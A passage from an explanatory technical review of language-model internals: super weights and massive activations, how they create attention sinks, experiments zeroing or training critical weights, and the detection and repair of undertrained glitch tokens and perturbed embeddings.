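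Removing ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that writes out long chains of reasoning, raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but cut its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 97.6% to 4%. OLMo-7B had shown the opposite pattern, with an enormous rise in perplexity and a modest loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 probably did so badly on the problems because it had to continue from its own output, where small errors can build up over thousands of tokens. A perplexity test avoids this by always supplying the correct preceding text.

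An expert contains millions of weights, so these results do not show whether removing a single weight can do the same damage in such a model. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) tested this by applying the spike search to every expert in several models. Zeroing one weight in each of three experts stopped a Qwen3 model from writing coherent text, and these were the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Three other models had activation spikes, but zeroing the candidate weights did not make their text incoherent.

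Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is more vulnerable because its training let experts specialise more, but did not test this. Some candidates in the search appeared with one prompt but disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 prompts. In some cases spikes remained after the removal but no longer pointed to any particular weight in the down-projection, so their source may lie elsewhere in the model. The three negative results are better evidence than the ones based on size, but they don't rule out critical weights that this method cannot find.

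The damage also looks different under different sampling settings. At ordinary settings, the altered Qwen3 model often ended its message immediately. Wesel obtained the strings of repeated symbols with a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely.

### Training the critical weights

If a few weights matter so much, it might seem efficient to adapt a model to a new task by training only those. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with 2,251 questions from ARC-Easy. They let a chosen set of weights change, kept all the others fixed, and tested the result on new questions. For OLMo-1B, the results were

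| Weights allowed to change | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Highest-ranked "super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
| Highest-ranked "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Low-rank change to the whole down-projection | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

The last row uses LoRA, which adds the product of two small trained matrices to each large one, so that every entry can change in a coordinated way. Training the highest-ranked weights reduced the model's performance to chance, while training the same number of random positions in the same kind of matrix improved it. Training the highest-ranked weights also lowered OLMo-7B's score to about 26%. The researchers ran the random comparison only once, on OLMo-1B. The test with neighbours is not very informative,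 because a model's coordinates have no natural order and adjacent entries may be unrelated.

A larger problem is that Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 positions must be something else. The replication paper says in one place that the researchers ranked weights by size, and in another that the training experiments used the positions published by Yu and colleagues. Since only two positions were published for this model, most of the trained weights were probably just very large ones.

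Even so, there is a good reason why an important weight might be a bad one to train. Zeroing a weight shows how much the model loses when the weight's whole contribution disappears. Training needs a small change that improves some answers and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Suppose a weight w multiplies an intermediate number x, and the product goes into an output y. If L is the loss, then

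change in y = (change in w) · x

slope of L with respect to w = (slope of L with respect to y) · x

curvature of L with respect to w = (curvature of L with respect to y) · x²

If x is 100 times larger than usual, the same change in w moves the output 100 times as far, and the curvature is 10,000 times as large. When curvature is high, a step can easily overshoot the best value of w.

The training method, AdamW, makes this worse because it rescales the slope for each weight, so that weights with large and small slopes move by roughly similar amounts. With the settings in this experiment, a weight would typically move by up to about 0.0001 per step, or 0.04 over the roughly 420 steps of training. The trained weights changed by 8.2% on average, which is about 0.016 for a weight of 0.2. Such a change moves the output by a negligible 0.0016 if the intermediate number is 0.1, but by 1.6 if it is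 100. Because the spikes at super weights appear on every text, the shift also affects every text, including those the model already handled correctly. A random weight usually multiplies a modest number that varies from text to text, so training can use it to adjust some answers without disturbing the others.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though they do not prove it, in which large weights and large activations produce large updates, which lead to still larger ones. They do prove that any small set of separate positions covers only a tiny fraction of the directions in which training could usefully move the model. This could explain why random positions did worse than LoRA, but not why one choice of positions ended in collapse, because it applies equally to every choice.

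Their measurements give the curvature argument only weak support. In a small Qwen2.5 model, the intermediate numbers at most candidate positions were 5 to 10 times larger than average, so the curvature should have been 25 to 100 times that at random positions. The median ratio was 0.86, so the typical candidate had slightly less curvature than a random weight. The mean ratio was 2.5 and the highest was 74.5. The candidates look more like mostly ordinary weights with a few very sensitive ones, though the researchers read the results as confirming the trend. A more direct test would train only the two published super weights in OLMo-1B, then train the other highest-ranked weights with those two fixed.

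## How one weight comes to control the whole network

Removing a super weight damages the network through a few extreme values that the weight helps to create, called massive activations. They are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical values in the residual stream and appear in the same few coordinates whatever the text. They occur at only a few tokens, almost always the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break.

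Sun and colleagues followed the largest values in the stream from block to block. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear suddenly in the fourth of the 64 blocks and disappear in block 62. In Qwen3-8B, they appear in block 14 of 72, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. All five are feed-forward blocks. In between, the values hardly change, because the middle blocks typically add amounts to the affected coordinates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values already there.

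### The quadratic amplifier

The formula for the feed-forward block shows how it can produce such large numbers from an ordinary input. Let h be the normalised input at one token, g_i and u_i the i-th rows of the gate and up projections, and D_ki the entry of the down-projection in row k and column i. Output coordinate k is then

output_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(g_i·h) · (u_i·h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. Sun and colleagues found that at the spiking tokens of Llama 2 7B, the gate's results pass through SiLU nearly unchanged, so the formula simplifies to

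output_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki · (g_i·h) · (u_i·h)

Every term now multiplies two linear functions of h, which makes the sum a quadratic form. Any quadratic form can be rewritten using a set of perpendicular directions s_m of length 1 (its eigenvectors), each with a strength λ_m (its eigenvalue):

output_k ≈ Σ_m λ_m · (s_m·h)²

For most coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, and its direction s determines the output almost alone. Normalisation gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so s·h equals √d times the cosine of the angle θ between h and s. Therefore

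output_k ≈ λ · (s·h)² = λ · d · cos²θ

A token whose cosine with s is 0.9 gets (0.9/0.05)² = 324 times the output of a token whose cosine is 0.05.

The dominant eigenvalue can come from a single weight. Sun and colleagues found that the down-projection has unusually large entries for the spiking coordinates, and that the gate and up rows feeding those entries are nearly parallel. If g_i and u_i both point exactly along s, their term in the sum is

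D_ki · |g_i| · |u_i| · (s·h)²

and λ is approximately D_ki · |g_i| · |u_i|. The strength of the amplifier is then proportional to one entry of the down-projection, which is the super weight. Setting it to zero removes nearly all of the spike in coordinate k. Other entries in the same column multiply the same intermediate number, so they produce spikes in other coordinates at the same tokens, always in the same proportions.

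*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that can be used to check the formula. In Qwen3-8B, the dominant eigenvalue is 17.6, which is 41 times the next, and the first token has a cosine of 0.46 with the corresponding eigenvector. With 4,096 coordinates, the formula predicts a spike of about 17.6 × 4,096 × 0.46² ≈ 15,000. In three models that combine Qwen3-8B with an image encoder, the largest value at the spiking text token ranged from about 13,000 to 24,000.

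Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that SiLU is nearly linear, which held even approximately in only one of the six models they tested. They show that the output grows with the square of the input even without this assumption. Suppose one input coordinate has a large value x. The gate's results are then large in magnitude, and SiLU passes the positive ones and blocks the negative ones. Each term that passes contains one factor of x from the gate and another from the up projection, so it grows with x².

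In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the decisive input is coordinate 894. In one five-token test text, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. When this coordinate is large, column 1417 of the down-projection determines almost the entire output. To test this, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors and moved each vector's largest value into a chosen coordinate. The output spiked when they chose coordinate 894, but not coordinate 0 or 1742.

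The objection therefore applies more to the approximation than to the direction it identifies. Ngnawé and colleagues used the full formula with SiLU to search for the input direction that produces the largest spike. In six models, that direction matched the eigenvector with a cosine of at least 0.999. The approximation fails for inputs that point the opposite way, because the quadratic form gives h and −h the same output. In the real block, one can produce a value in the tens of thousands and the other almost nothing.

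### Why the first token spikes

Sun and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced a spike there, though they rarely do so later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

Position matters because the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention share for itself is always 1, whatever the queries and keys, so each attention block multiplies its normalised vector by the same matrix in every text. The early blocks therefore push first tokens consistently towards the direction s. Delimiters reach s in a similar way. Their embeddings align with the learned scaling weights in the normalisation step, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large, and several early heads then direct most of a delimiter's attention to itself.

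Ngnawé and colleagues found that a random vector can produce the spike without any real token in the input. In a model based on Qwen3-4B, they used one random vector at a time as the whole input. All 4,096 random vectors with the length of a typical token embedding, 1.1, produced the spike, compared with 0.1% of vectors 40 times as long. The blocks before the amplifier add outputs with a combined length of 20 to 34. These outputs turn a short vector toward the direction s, with a cosine of 0.88, while a very long vector mostly keeps its own direction. Short random vectors produced the spike almost every time in eight of the ten models tested.

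### From a spike to an attention sink

The next step depends on normalisation. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, with typical values of about 1, and a spike puts 1,000 into one coordinate and 500 into another. The vector's length rises from 64 to about 1,120. Normalisation brings the length back to 64, so the two spiking coordinates become 57.1 and 28.6 and all the others shrink to about 0.06. Two tokens with the same spike and unrelated values everywhere else then have a cosine similarity above 0.99. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that spiking tokens differ before the amplifier but are nearly identical after it.

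Attention blocks in the middle layers thus receive almost the same vector at the first token of every text, and each head's key for that token is also almost the same across texts. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so most of the attention goes to the first token regardless of its meaning. Such a token is called an attention sink.

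A sink can be useful because a head's attention shares must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the value vectors at sinks as close to zero. A head that directs its attention to a sink therefore adds almost nothing to the stream and is effectively switched off for the current token.

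The example also shows why removing one weight affects every later layer. If the weight behind the 1,000 is set to zero and the 500 in the other coordinate remains, the two normalised values change from 57.1 and 28.6 to about 0.1 and 63.5. The new vector is still nearly constant, but its cosine with the old one is only about 0.45. Every later head now computes a different key for the first token, even though the head's own weights are unchanged. Some heads that were effectively off may start to mix in content from other tokens, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

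### Preventing the spike in a trained model

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the spikes cause the sinks. In LLaMA-3-8B, they removed the output of the first layer's feed-forward block at the first token only, a special marker for the beginning of the text. The marker's vector normally becomes more than a hundred times as long as other tokens' vectors, but after the removal it stayed within twice their length. In the intact model, between 85% and 100% of heads gave the marker at least 30% of their attention on average, but after the removal no head at any depth did.

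The same intervention eliminated another effect, the compression of representations. Researchers measure compression by collecting the vectors of all the tokens in a text at one layer and calculating their entropy, which is low when most of their total squared length lies along a few directions. In LLaMA-3-8B, the entropy normally falls to 0.02 in the middle layers, but without the spike it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5.

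Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a spike must produce this drop. If M is the squared length of the spiking vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

share of squared length along the main direction ≥ M / (M + R)

If one vector in a 100-token text is 100 times as long as each of the others, M/(M + R) is 10,000/10,099, or about 99%. This bound holds however varied the other 99 vectors are. So low entropy of this kind is not evidence that the model has discarded information about the text, although the researchers suggest that the middle layers do discard redundant information.

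Spikes are less strictly linked to sinks than to compression. In some models, sinks persisted after the compression had gone. Spikes build up in stages in Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, so the researchers had to remove the output of several blocks. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), spikes appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This order is consistent with spikes causing sinks, but the paper concludes from its own interventions that the causal link depends on the architecture.

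Removing the extreme values also damages a model's answers. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the first token's vector as it entered the attention blocks of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. When they zeroed the coordinates with the largest values, accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 86.7% to 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates lowered accuracy to 57.5%.

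### Training models without spikes or sinks

To test whether language models need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, a head counts as having a sink if it gives more than 30% of its attention, on average, to some token in the first half of the text.

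| Design or training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded curve (DynamicTanh) instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head, set by the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

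All five models predict text about equally well. Extra normalisation limits how much each block can add to the stream, which removes most of the spike but leaves the sinks. The bounded curve acts on each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate can no longer shrink the others. The model with this curve still develops sinks at the first token, through some other mechanism. Gates let each head switch off directly, and both sinks and spikes nearly disappear. Training only on predictions with a long preceding context reduces the sinks but makes the spikes ten times as large.

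The feed-forward amplifier is not essential either. A model made entirely of attention blocks still reached values of 637, though its perplexity was slightly worse, at 10.8. Its values built up gradually over many layers, so no single weight is likely to control them.

Further experiments suggest that spikes can be separated from sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes small models in which a weighted selection of earlier outputs replaced the plain sum in the residual stream. The largest value fell by 60%, but the share of attention going to sinks did not fall. Spikes have also persisted after some changes that might be expected to remove them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they remained when the residual stream was split into two. OpenAI's GPT OSS models give every head a learned option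 to discard attention, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found spikes in them.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts one explanation for why standard training produces spikes even if they are unnecessary. Many later positions attend to a sink token, so during training it accumulates learning signals from all of them. Normalisation weakens these signals in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so a very large vector keeps them small. When researchers weakened the signals that pass through the value vectors, the spikes shrank but the sinks remained. On this account, sinks help spikes form during training, even though spikes help produce sinks when the finished model runs.

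### Dependence that training creates

Removing a spike from LLaMA-3-8B or Qwen3-4B shows what a finished model relies on, while training a new model without spikes shows what is necessary for good predictions. When a model is trained with spikes, its later layers adapt to them and stop working properly if the spikes suddenly disappear, but layers that develop without spikes adapt to something else.

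Shi and colleagues' results support this explanation. They added gates to attention in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B only during fine-tuning, after the models had learned to use sinks. With the gates, the 4B model averaged 69.8% accuracy on five tests, compared with 73.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 8B model averaged 71.4%, compared with 77.8%. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, gates present from the start of training did not increase perplexity.

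The clearest evidence comes from a method Shi and colleagues designed to weaken sinks. They again zeroed part of the first token's vector as it entered the attention blocks, but this time they chose the coordinates with the largest learned scaling weights. In one version, they did this only when testing a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. In the other, they also did it throughout fine-tuning. Without any zeroing, the fine-tuned model averaged 64.4% accuracy on five tests.

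| Share of coordinates zeroed | Only during testing | Also during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| 100% | 37.9% | 62.2% |

Zeroing the first token's entire vector severely damaged the performance of a model that had not been trained with it zeroed, but fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance. The model had evidently come to depend on that vector, but could largely learn to do without it.

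Shi and colleagues conclude that moderately weakening sinks is better than leaving them alone or removing them. The evidence that removal harms a trained model is much stronger than the evidence that weakening helps. The average gain was at most half a percentage point, and when they applied the method to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only during testing, all five scores fell slightly. The method also probably leaves the coordinates that carry the spike intact, since zeroing the largest values had reduced the same Qwen model's performance almost to chance.

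## Tokens with untrained embeddings, and embeddings altered on purpose

Training hardly changes the embeddings of tokens that almost never occur in the training text, such as the rare characters that produced no spike in Llama 2 7B. When a prompt contains such a token, the model receives a vector it has barely learned to use, and its output can be as strange as if someone had deliberately perturbed the model. Tokens that cause this are called glitch tokens.

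### Strings that GPT models could not repeat

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding glitch tokens by accident. They were clustering the embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and many of the clusters contained words with related meanings. When they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, the same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of these tokens did not belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. In GPT-J, they were the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from this average, compared with about 1.0 for a typical token.

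This position explains why they appeared so often. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, so two ordinary tokens, each at distance 1 from the average, are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A token at the average is only 1 away from both, so it is a closer neighbour to each than most real words are.

Rumbelow and Watkins then prompted OpenAI's models to repeat the strings. ChatGPT output "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An older instruction-following version of GPT-3 output "You're a jerk" for "StreamerBot". For " guiActiveUn", it output "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. The answer should not have varied, because the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. They guess that several tokens had almost equal scores and that tiny rounding errors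 determined which one the model chose.

The insults are anecdotes the researchers picked from thousands of replies. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), contains a better measurement. They gave three open models a prompt with three examples of a string being repeated, and then a new string to repeat.

| Model | 85 odd tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
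| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Unfamiliar spelling is not the problem, since the model can copy the nonsense strings. A tokeniser breaks a random string into short, common tokens with well-trained embeddings, which the model can copy one by one.

Rumbelow and Watkins looked for more cases by testing the entire vocabulary on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and found 374 tokens that the models had trouble repeating. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", but could easily produce "bsite" in other contexts. The other 133 caused the stranger behaviour.

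### Why these tokens received so little training

Most language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A string that is common in the tokeniser's sample of text therefore gets its own token, even if it is rare elsewhere. The tokens SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are the names of Reddit users who had posted huge numbers of comments in a forum for counting upwards. Other odd tokens look like pieces of code from online shops or log files from games. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to train the models was more carefully selected and left out much of this material.

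*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides strong evidence for this explanation. Land and Bartolo developed a test for undertrained tokens and applied it to models that share a tokeniser but differ in training data. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokeniser, and only 10 of its tokens failed the test. OLMo 7B uses essentially the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and 175 of its tokens failed. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokeniser, but not in the two versions of GPT-2 that they tested.

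A single document can be enough to create such a token. The tokeniser's training data is public for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its long undertrained tokens to one file that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be.

Byte-pair encoding also creates undertrained tokens when it builds longer tokens from shorter ones. For example, it builds " TheNitromeFan" from " TheNitrome", which stays in the vocabulary. If " TheNitrome" almost never occurs without "Fan" after it, the tokeniser almost always produces the longer token, and the shorter one hardly ever appears in the tokenised training data.

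Further training does not necessarily remove the problem. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that the odd responses of instruction-following GPT-3 models correlated with those of their base models.

### Where untrained embeddings end up

Some models also use their embedding table as the output matrix (tied embeddings), while others keep the two separate (untied embeddings). This matters because reading tokens and scoring possible next tokens produce different training signals.

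Suppose h is the final vector in the residual stream and u_i is the output vector for token i, so that the token's logit is u_i·h. If the model gives the token a probability p_i, the slope of the loss with respect to u_i is

(p_i − 1)·h if token i is the correct next token

p_i·h if it is not

Training moves each vector against the gradient of the loss, so the vector of a token that is never correct always moves in the direction −h, by an amount proportional to p_i. All such vectors get nearly the same updates and end up pointing in a similar direction, away from the average h. This keeps the tokens' logits low, which is useful because they are never the right answer.

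When a model has separate input and output embedding tables, a token's input embedding gets a training signal only if the token occurs in the text. Otherwise it stays at its random starting value, unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If decay removes 0.001% of a vector's length per step, less than 1% remains after 500,000 steps. When the model uses one table for both, the output training signal also changes the input vector, even if the token never occurs. That signal moves the vector to keep the token's score low, so the vector's position has little to do with what the string means.

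GPT-J has separate tables, so decay should leave its untrained embeddings near zero. Instead, they are near the average embedding, which is far from zero. According to *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), a post by Watkins, the average embedding has a length of 1.72 and a typical one has a length of about 2. These figures are consistent with each embedding being the sum of a constant vector and a part specific to the token. For ordinary tokens, the specific part has a length of about 1 and is roughly at right angles to the constant vector, which gives a total length of √(1.72² + 1²) ≈ 1.99. For untrained tokens, the specific part has shrunk almost to zero. It is unclear why the constant vector is so large.

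Closeness to the average embedding does not identify odd tokens in every model. In GPT2-small, the average distance is 3.39. Rumbelow and Watkins's list of odd tokens includes the closest token, " externalToEVA", at 1.53, but also two of the farthest, "soDeliveryDate" at 5.41 and "inventoryQuantity" at 5.23. In GPT2-xl, the closest tokens are common ones such as " It" and " That", and "rawdownload" is the farthest. Both models use a shared table, so sharing alone does not determine where odd tokens lie. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the models may have started training with different random values.

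### Finding undertrained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo's method takes these differences into account. It has three steps.

They first examine the tokeniser without running the model. Some tokens contain only part of a character and cannot be shown as text. Others are unreachable, meaning that converting the token to text and tokenising that text gives a different result. They set both kinds aside because neither can be put into an ordinary prompt.

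Next, they rank the remaining tokens. For models with separate tables, the indicator is the length of the input embedding, and the shortest are the most suspicious. For models with a shared table, they use the common direction of untrained output vectors. They start from a set of tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as placeholders reserved for later use or bytes that never occur in valid text, and average their vectors to get a reference u_ref. The indicator for token i is its cosine distance from this reference:

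distance_i = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (|u_i| · |u_ref|)

A token whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the reference has a distance close to 0 and has probably had little training.

In the last step, the researchers test whether the model will repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible. The first shows a device that has copied its input exactly many times. The second asks what the string means, after an example whose answer begins by quoting the string. The third repeats the string over and over. The model produces three tokens after each prompt, and the researchers record the highest probability it gives the target token. If this stays below 1% on all three prompts, they count the token as confirmed.

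| Model | Vocabulary | Shared table | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | No | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo 7B v1.7 | 50,280 | No | 993 | 175 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32,000 | No | 639 | 20 |
| Llama-3 8B | 128,256 | No | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Yes | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Yes | 5,117 | 800 |
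| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | No | 2,966 | 2,450 |

The confirmed tokens usually make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so there are probably more beyond the 2% limit. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different numbers of confirmed tokens, so the tokeniser is not the only factor.

Land and Bartolo could check the indicators directly on OLMo, because its developers supplied data on how often each token occurs in the training text. The indicators followed these counts closely, from tokens that never occur to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on every token they could test. Of the 191 tokens that failed, the 2% screening had already flagged 175.

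The method depends on details of training that developers often do not document. Pythia's developers applied weight decay only to the embeddings used at each step, so its untrained embeddings are short but not close to zero. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, and the length of its input embeddings did not help identify untrained tokens.

The prompts also test only whether a model can produce a token, not whether it can read it. In Jamba, a hybrid transformer model, the token that marks the start of a text is well trained as an input, but the model gives it a probability of about 0.00000001 as an output because it never has to predict that token. A token can also pass the test with these very repetitive prompts and still cause errors in normal use.

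### Newer models, and repair without retraining

Glitch tokens persisted after GPT-3. In January 2025, a LessWrong post listed anomalous tokens in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of similar problems in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also cites a newer detection method, GlitchMiner, which uses gradients to search the vocabulary. The slope of a score with respect to a token's embedding gives an estimate of how much the score would change if another token replaced that one, so such a search can test the most promising tokens first.

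Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. On average, 14.9% counted as glitch tokens, far more than in Land and Bartolo's results, mostly because the definitions differ. Tang and colleagues count a token if the model fails even once to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. An instruction-following Llama-3.1 8B failed at least one of these tests on 22,026 tokens and failed to repeat 11,733 correctly. Some well-trained tokens probably count too, because an embedding doesn't guarantee that the model can recover the token's spelling.

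The simplest repair is to delete the merge that creates a bad token, so that the tokeniser produces its parts instead. This fixed 37% of the bad tokens in Llama-3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke so many good ones that the share of bad tokens rose in both models. For example, the tokeniser has to form the bad token "rastructure" before it can form the good token "Infrastructure".

Tang and colleagues therefore leave the tokeniser unchanged and replace bad tokens after it has run. For each bad token, they list the ways of writing the same bytes with tokens that passed all the tests. They keep the eight most promising sequences, try each in a set of prompts, and confirm the best on separate prompts. The confirmed replacements go into a table. When a bad token appears in an input, the program looks it up and passes the replacement sequence to the model, whose weights stay the same.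 They compare this method with three repairs that work inside the model.

| Repair | What it changes | Bad tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in the later layers | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | A small LoRA addition that switches on for bad tokens | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that enter the model | 85.1% |

The average share of bad tokens fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. The program never replaces good tokens, so they cannot get worse when tested on their own.

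Since the weights did not change, the models could evidently handle these strings when given better-trained embeddings for them. The repair rate was still 82.2% when only repetition was scored, so the repairs cannot be due entirely to shorter tokens making spelling and counting easier, as they may for any string, however well trained its embedding is. The gain was smaller on more realistic tasks. For 2,000 bad tokens in each of five models, average accuracy at answering questions about names, copying text and completing code rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The remaining errors may have other causes, such as the model not knowing the answer.

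### Changing embeddings on purpose

GlitchEdit is a controlled experiment in altering embeddings. It mixes a bad token's vector with the vectors of one to ten good neighbours, tries different proportions, and keeps a mixture that passes its tests. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it repaired 154,382 of 265,098 bad tokens and damaged only 182 of about 1.6 million good ones. Side effects this small are expected, because changing an untied embedding affects only texts that contain its token.

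Watkins has published a series of more exploratory experiments with GPT-J. The first, a study of spelling, found 26 directions in the embedding space, one for each letter of the alphabet. The direction that best matched a token's embedding corresponded to its first letter 98% of the time. Subtracting enough of the first letter's direction made GPT-J give a wrong first letter, but in almost all cases the model could still define the word. When Watkins subtracted much more, the definition changed too. The definition of " hatred" went from "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" to "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Pushing embeddings in random directions had the same effect, so the loss of meaning was unrelated to spelling.

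*Mapping the semantic void III* (2024) measures this decline. Watkins added random vectors to the embeddings of ten words, including " trumpet", " thief" and " DNA", using 100 vectors at each of seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6. GPT-J then completed "A typical definition of" followed by the altered token, and Watkins counted how often key words from the original definition appeared. They became rarer as the vectors got longer, but some still appeared at 4.6, more than twice the length of the original embedding.

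The high dimension of the embedding space helps explain this tolerance. A random vector of length 4.6 spreads over 4,096 perpendicular directions, so its typical component along any one is 4.6/√4096 ≈ 0.07. The word-specific part of the embedding has a length of about 1 in a single direction, so a later block that responds to that direction can still detect it.

In a second version, Watkins rescaled each altered embedding so that it was as far from the average as the original. The definitions deteriorated much faster, and almost nothing remained once the embedding moved by more than 1. Watkins infers that meaning survives movement away from the average better than movement around it.

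Normalisation can account for at least part of this difference. After noise of length 4.6 is added, the specific part still has length 1 and the whole vector has length √(1.72² + 1² + 4.6²) ≈ 5.0, so the specific part is a fifth as long as the vector that the first block receives. Rescaling shrinks both the noise and the specific part by a factor of about 4.7 but leaves the constant part at 1.72. The specific part then has length 0.21 in a vector of length 2.0, or about a tenth. Rescaling therefore halves the specific part's share of the vector's length, while its ratio to the noise stays the same.

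### Points that belong to no token

*Mapping the semantic void* replaces the embedding with a random point. Watkins sampled 100 points at each of 112 distances from the average embedding and asked GPT-J to define them. Close to the average, nearly all the definitions were about people who did or did not belong to a group. The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, where many were about small round objects, holes or members of royal families. Beyond about 500, group membership dominated again. Watkins tentatively describes this as a primitive ontology arranged in layers around the average.

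The counts are measurements, but the categories are less reliable because Watkins chose the key words after reading the answers. Some categories also changed with the wording of the prompt. With "According to the dictionary", the model mostly defined points near the average as "to be" or "to become".

Several readers objected that the layers are partly products of geometry and normalisation. Watkins had described the token embeddings as lying where two thin spherical shells intersect, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, random points from a single bell-shaped cloud lie in a thin shell around any centre one chooses. Normalisation makes distance matter in a particular way. A point at distance r from the average, in a random direction, has a cosine of about

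1.72 / √(1.72² + r²)

with the average itself. This is 0.998 at a distance of 0.1, 0.86 at 1, 0.17 at 10 and 0.003 at 500. Near the average, GPT-J's first block receives almost the same vector every time. Far away, it receives little more than a random direction, and moving even farther makes no difference to it. This explains why the answers stop changing at both extremes, though not why they are about groups.

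Over 95% of GPT-J's token embeddings are between 0.9 and 1.1 from their average. Watkins sampled 1,000 random points from this range, and 93.7% of the definitions GPT-J gave for them fell into four vague categories, the largest being group membership at 62.9%. Almost none were specific definitions like the one it gives for " trumpet". Being at a typical distance is therefore not enough to make a point work as a particular word, and the regions where points do so must fill a tiny part of the space. *Mapping the semantic void II* searches for meaningful points along the lines that connect pairs of tokens, which works some of the time.

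Other models also give vague answers like GPT-J's. In *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins repeated the test on 16 models without instruction training, using 50 points at each distance. Nine of them produced the exact phrase "a person who is not a member of the clergy" at least once. As a control, Watkins also prompted models to define an empty pair of quotation marks, with no embedding altered. GPT-J again described a member of a group, and GPT-4's base model gave the phrase about the clergy.

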